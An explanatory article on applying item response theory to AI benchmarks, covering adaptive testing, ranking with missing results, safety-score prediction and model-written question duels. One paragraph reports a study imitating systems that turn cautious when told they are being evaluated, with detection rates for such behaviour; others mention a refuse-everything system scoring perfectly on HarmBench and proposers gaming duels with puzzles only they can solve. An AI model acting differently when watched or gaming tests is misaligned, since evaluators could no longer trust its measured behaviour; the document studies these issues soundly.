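When two systems are far apart in ability, no item measures both well. Suppose their abilities are 0 and 4, and both take the same 100 items, half at difficulty 0 and half at difficulty 4. For each system, half of the items are nearly useless, and the standard error of the gap between the systems is 0.39 logits. If each system instead takes 100 items at its own level, the standard error falls to 0.28. A shared test would need about 190 items to match that. Results from the separate tests can be compared only if the difficulties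 of all the items are already on one scale.

### Adaptive testing

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the system's earlier answers. It starts near the middle of the scale, estimates the system's ability from the first answer, and then gives the most informative remaining item. These are the first steps of a made-up test under the Rasch model, using a bell-curve prior for ability with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

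| Item | Difficulty | Result | Estimated ability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | solved | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | missed | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | solved | 0.8 |

After three items the standard error is still about one logit, so the test needs many more. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) stops the test when the standard error falls below a chosen value, but never before 30 items or after 500. It picks each item at random from the five most informative, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on one type.

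The percentage correct on an adaptive test is useless for comparing systems. The test is designed to select items that a system has an even chance of solving, so weak and strong systems both tend to solve about half.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* measured how much adaptive testing helps. The researchers calibrated six benchmarks on 102 open language models, using the two-parameter model. They then tested between 61 and 94 saved versions of each of six other systems, taken during training. They compared three methods to see where any improvement came from. The table shows two kinds of error, both better when lower. The error in rank is the gap between a system's rank as predicted from one benchmark and its actual rank on another test of the same capability. Fluctuation is how much the score varies between successive versions, relative to the total gain during training.

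| Measure | Number of items | Random items, percentage correct | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in rank | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in rank | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Error in rank | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Fluctuation | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Fluctuation | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

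Most of the improvement in predicting ranks comes from using estimated abilities instead of percentages, while most of the reduction in fluctuation comes from choosing items adaptively. With 500 items, all three methods predict ranks about equally well.

In tests of 100 MMLU items, adaptive selection also included fewer mislabelled items, 0.01 on average compared with 0.75 for random selection. The two-parameter model multiplies an item's information by the square of its discrimination, and mislabelled items tend to discriminate poorly, so the procedure rarely picks them.

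These results come from fairly small systems in training, not from leading commercial ones, for which calibration is harder. A much stronger system would soon reach the items that none of the 102 calibration systems solved, and the calibration data cannot be used to rank those items by difficulty. The researchers therefore recommend recalibrating regularly with new systems.

An adaptive test can also predict scores less accurately than a test of randomly chosen questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers often rerun a benchmark of 519 questions, which takes about three hours each time. The study used 287 earlier runs to calibrate the questions, then predicted the full scores of 287 later runs. The next table gives the average prediction error in percentage points.

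| Questions used | Random | Fixed set spread over all difficulties | Adaptive, Rasch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With 50 questions or fewer, Rasch adaptive testing was the worst method. An adaptive test based on several abilities did better than random selection at every length, with an error of 2.0 points at 100 questions. This suggests a single ability described the agent poorly, and a short run of questions at one difficulty level missed some of what the benchmark covers. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of shortened benchmarks, also warns that adaptively chosen items may no longer represent the whole test. She and Lin corrected for this by using the fitted model to predict the result on every question they had not asked.

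In the end the team deployed the fixed sets. Every run uses the same questions, so developers can see which ones the agent began failing after a change. The questions can also run in parallel because none depends on an earlier answer.

### Predicting safety scores

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied these methods to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks, with up to 192 systems. On three of the benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen questions, roughly 1–3% of each benchmark, predicted a system's full score with 18–34% less error than ten random questions. The advantage shrank as the tests got longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

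Part of the problem is that an adaptive test favours items with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high only by chance. The researchers split the systems into two halves and used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. In the other half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Adding priors that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

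A short test that accurately predicts a benchmark score has the same flaws as the benchmark. A system that refused every request would get a perfect score on HarmBench, and ten well-chosen questions would predict that score very well. Systems that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues state that reproducing a benchmark's scores with fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

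A system might also behave differently when it is being tested. To imitate this, the researchers told systems that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When a system became cautious only on certain questions, a statistical check for answer patterns that are unusual for the estimated ability flagged at least 90% of runs. When a system became cautious on every question, its answers mostly resembled those of an ordinary but safer system, and its estimated ability rose by a median of 1.7 logits. The check flagged only 35% of these runs, and it also flags 10% of normal systems. Comparing the new ability estimate with an earlier one caught 84% of the runs with caution on every question, but this requires an earlier test in which the system behaved normally.

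### When the weaker system has the higher average

Percentage scores can put two systems in the wrong order if the systems took different items. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard items, and a tester runs the weaker system, W, on the easy and medium items and the stronger one, S, on the medium and hard items.

| System | Easy items solved | Medium items solved | Hard items solved | Average |
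|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 88 | 50 | not tested | 69% |
| S | not tested | 73 | 27 | 50% |

W appears to lead by 19 percentage points. But on the medium items, which both systems took, S leads by 23. We can use these shared items to fill in the missing results:

1. On the medium items, S has log-odds of 1 and W has log-odds of 0, so S is one logit more able.
2. W's log-odds are 2 on the easy items and 0 on the medium ones, so the easy items are 2 logits easier. In the same way, S's results show that the hard items are 2 logits harder than the medium ones.
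3. S's log-odds on the easy items should therefore be 1 + 2 = 3, which is a 95% chance of success. W's log-odds on the hard items should be 0 − 2 = −2, which is 12%.

On the full benchmark, S's expected score would be 65% and W's would be 50%. Without the medium items, we could not correct the scores, because W's 88% on easy items and S's 27% on hard ones are consistent with any gap in ability, depending on how much harder the hard items are.

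Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated how badly averages can distort rankings in this way, varying the share of missing results and the range of difficulty. The rank correlation between averages and true abilities fell as low as 0.24 when the missing results depended on difficulty, so that some systems faced mostly easy items and others mostly hard ones. It never fell below 0.77 when results were missing at random, and with complete data, averages ranked the systems well. Rankings from a fitted two-parameter model had a correlation of at least 0.993 with the true ranking in every condition.

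The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because Kang generated all the answers from the same two-parameter model. The simulation shows that averages can fail badly even when the data are ideal for item response theory, but it doesn't show how well the theory would work on real results. The simulation also needed some overlap, with each system answering at least two items and at least three systems answering each item.

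Results may be missing because they were bad. Suppose a system has an ability of 1 on half of a set of benchmarks and −1 on the other half, and its developer publishes only the better half. A model fitted to the published scores would put the system's ability at 1, and readers couldn't detect the mistake from those scores.

### Average performance or ability?

Even with complete data, average scores and estimated abilities can lead to different comparisons of two systems. In this made-up example, two systems take the same 1,000 items, all of difficulty 0. Half of the items have a discrimination of 2 and the other half 0.5.

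| System | High-discrimination items solved | Low-discrimination items solved | Percentage correct | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 350 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 60% | 0.4 |
| N | 250 of 500 | 350 of 500 | 60% | 0.1 |

M gets the higher ability because high-discrimination items carry more weight. The Rasch model would rate the two systems as equal.

If the 1,000 items are a fair sample of the work a company needs done, M and N would complete the same share of it, and the company would have no reason to prefer M. If the items only serve to predict performance on other tasks, ability may be the better guide, as it was for predicting ranks in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. That holds only if the other tasks depend on the same ability.

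Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators have to make this choice openly. They say that treating a score as evidence of capability assumes a theory of what capability is, and that most benchmark reports leave this theory unstated. They analysed the results of seven small open-weight systems on eight tasks under four such theories. Averages and latent abilities mostly ranked the systems alike. Results differed more between the two theories that divided capability into separate skills. Poor results on film recommendations counted as evidence of weak social reasoning under one theory, but the same systems scored much higher on social reasoning under the other, which allowed for a lack of world knowledge.

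Jo and Wilson acknowledge that developers may prefer a plain average because it is quick to calculate and easy to communicate. A tester can often keep that advantage by fitting a model first and then reporting each system's expected score on a stated mix of tasks. On equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items, S's expected score is 65% and W's is 50%. On a mix of 80% easy, 10% medium and 10% hard items, S's would be 86% and W's 77%. S's lead falls from 15 percentage points to 9 between the two mixes, so the size of the lead means little unless the report gives the mix.

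### What to check in a comparison

Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish a card with their main assumptions. A reader who has no such card can still ask the following questions about a claim that one system beats another:

1. **Did both systems take the same items?** If not, the comparison needs shared items or an existing calibration, and the report should say how many items or systems connect the two sets.
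2. **Were enough items near the systems' level?** If both systems score above 95%, even a large test may contain little information about the gap.
3. **Could chance explain the lead?** Suppose two systems take the same 500 items. One solves 60 that the other misses, and the other solves 45 that the first one misses. The lead is 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 2, so the systems may well be equal.
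4. **What does the score represent?** It might be an average on a stated mix of tasks, an ability on one scale or a set of separate skills.
5. **Did either system affect the choice of items?** A system that helped to screen the questions is at a disadvantage.
6. **Were the conditions the same?** Prompts, tools, time limits and the number of attempts can all change the result. Jo and Wilson add that most benchmarks use a single wording for each question, although rewording can change a system's answer.
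7. **Does the ranking hold under another reasonable method of scoring?** If it doesn't, the report should explain which items cause the difference.

### Questions written by the systems

All of these checks assume that someone can write items near the systems' level, but as systems improve, people may no longer be able to write hard enough ones. Two research groups propose letting the systems write questions for each other, an idea they take from mathematical duels in Renaissance Italy. In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia each set the other thirty problems. Tartaglia solved all the problems he was given, while Fior solved none.

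In *MathDuels*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 19 systems write 30 mathematics problems each and try to solve one another's. They fitted a Rasch model to the results and converted the abilities to Elo points, with one system fixed at 1500. A system's rating as an author is the average difficulty of its problems.

| System | Rating as solver | Rating as author | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
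| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2214 | 1624 | 1919 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2268 | 1473 | 1870 |

Gemini ranks first overall when both roles have equal weight, although GPT-5.4 is the better solver. GPT-5.4 would lead if solving counted for more than about 74% of the total. The uncertainty ranges of their overall ratings also overlap.

The systems had difficulty writing hard problems. Of the valid problems, 39% were solved by every system that attempted them, so those problems gave no information about which system was better. Xu and colleagues expect the test to become harder as stronger systems join. They report that 27.6% of the problems written by the two newest systems were too hard for at least one of the previous top three, compared with 8.0% of the other problems. But they count 275 problems by those two systems, which should have written only 60 in total, so it is unclear which problems the comparison covers.

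Someone also has to decide whether a disputed problem is valid. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.4, one of the models being compared, to do this. When they repeated the check with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the decisions on whether to keep a problem matched in 97.5% of cases. This is reassuring, although Gemini was also one of the models being compared.

*The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) avoids the need for a judge. One system proposes a puzzle to another. Each puzzle is a short computer program, and a solution is any input that makes the program return "true". The proposer must supply a working solution, and scores if its opponent fails to find one. In 918 duels between 18 systems, proposers scored in only about 16% of rounds. In 28%, the proposer's own solution was wrong, and in the rest the opponent solved the puzzle. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.69 with scores on Humanity's Last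 Exam and at 0.84 with scores on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The tournament cost about $2,400.

These correlations suggest that the duels measure something similar to tests written by people. But once people can no longer write hard enough questions, nobody will be able to repeat that check at the top of the scale. Both designs also need answers that a computer can verify, which rules out most work that depends on judgment.

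A proposer can also win by hiding information. For example, it can multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, which it knows only because it chose them. Henniger and Poesia found that the strongest proposers favoured puzzles based on codes and scrambled data, which had some of the lowest success rates. Most puzzles were still fair, in that 95% of the valid ones could be solved by the opponent or by the proposer when it tried again without its notes. Counting only puzzles that the proposer can solve again without its notes would remove many of the tricks, but it would require an extra attempt per puzzle.
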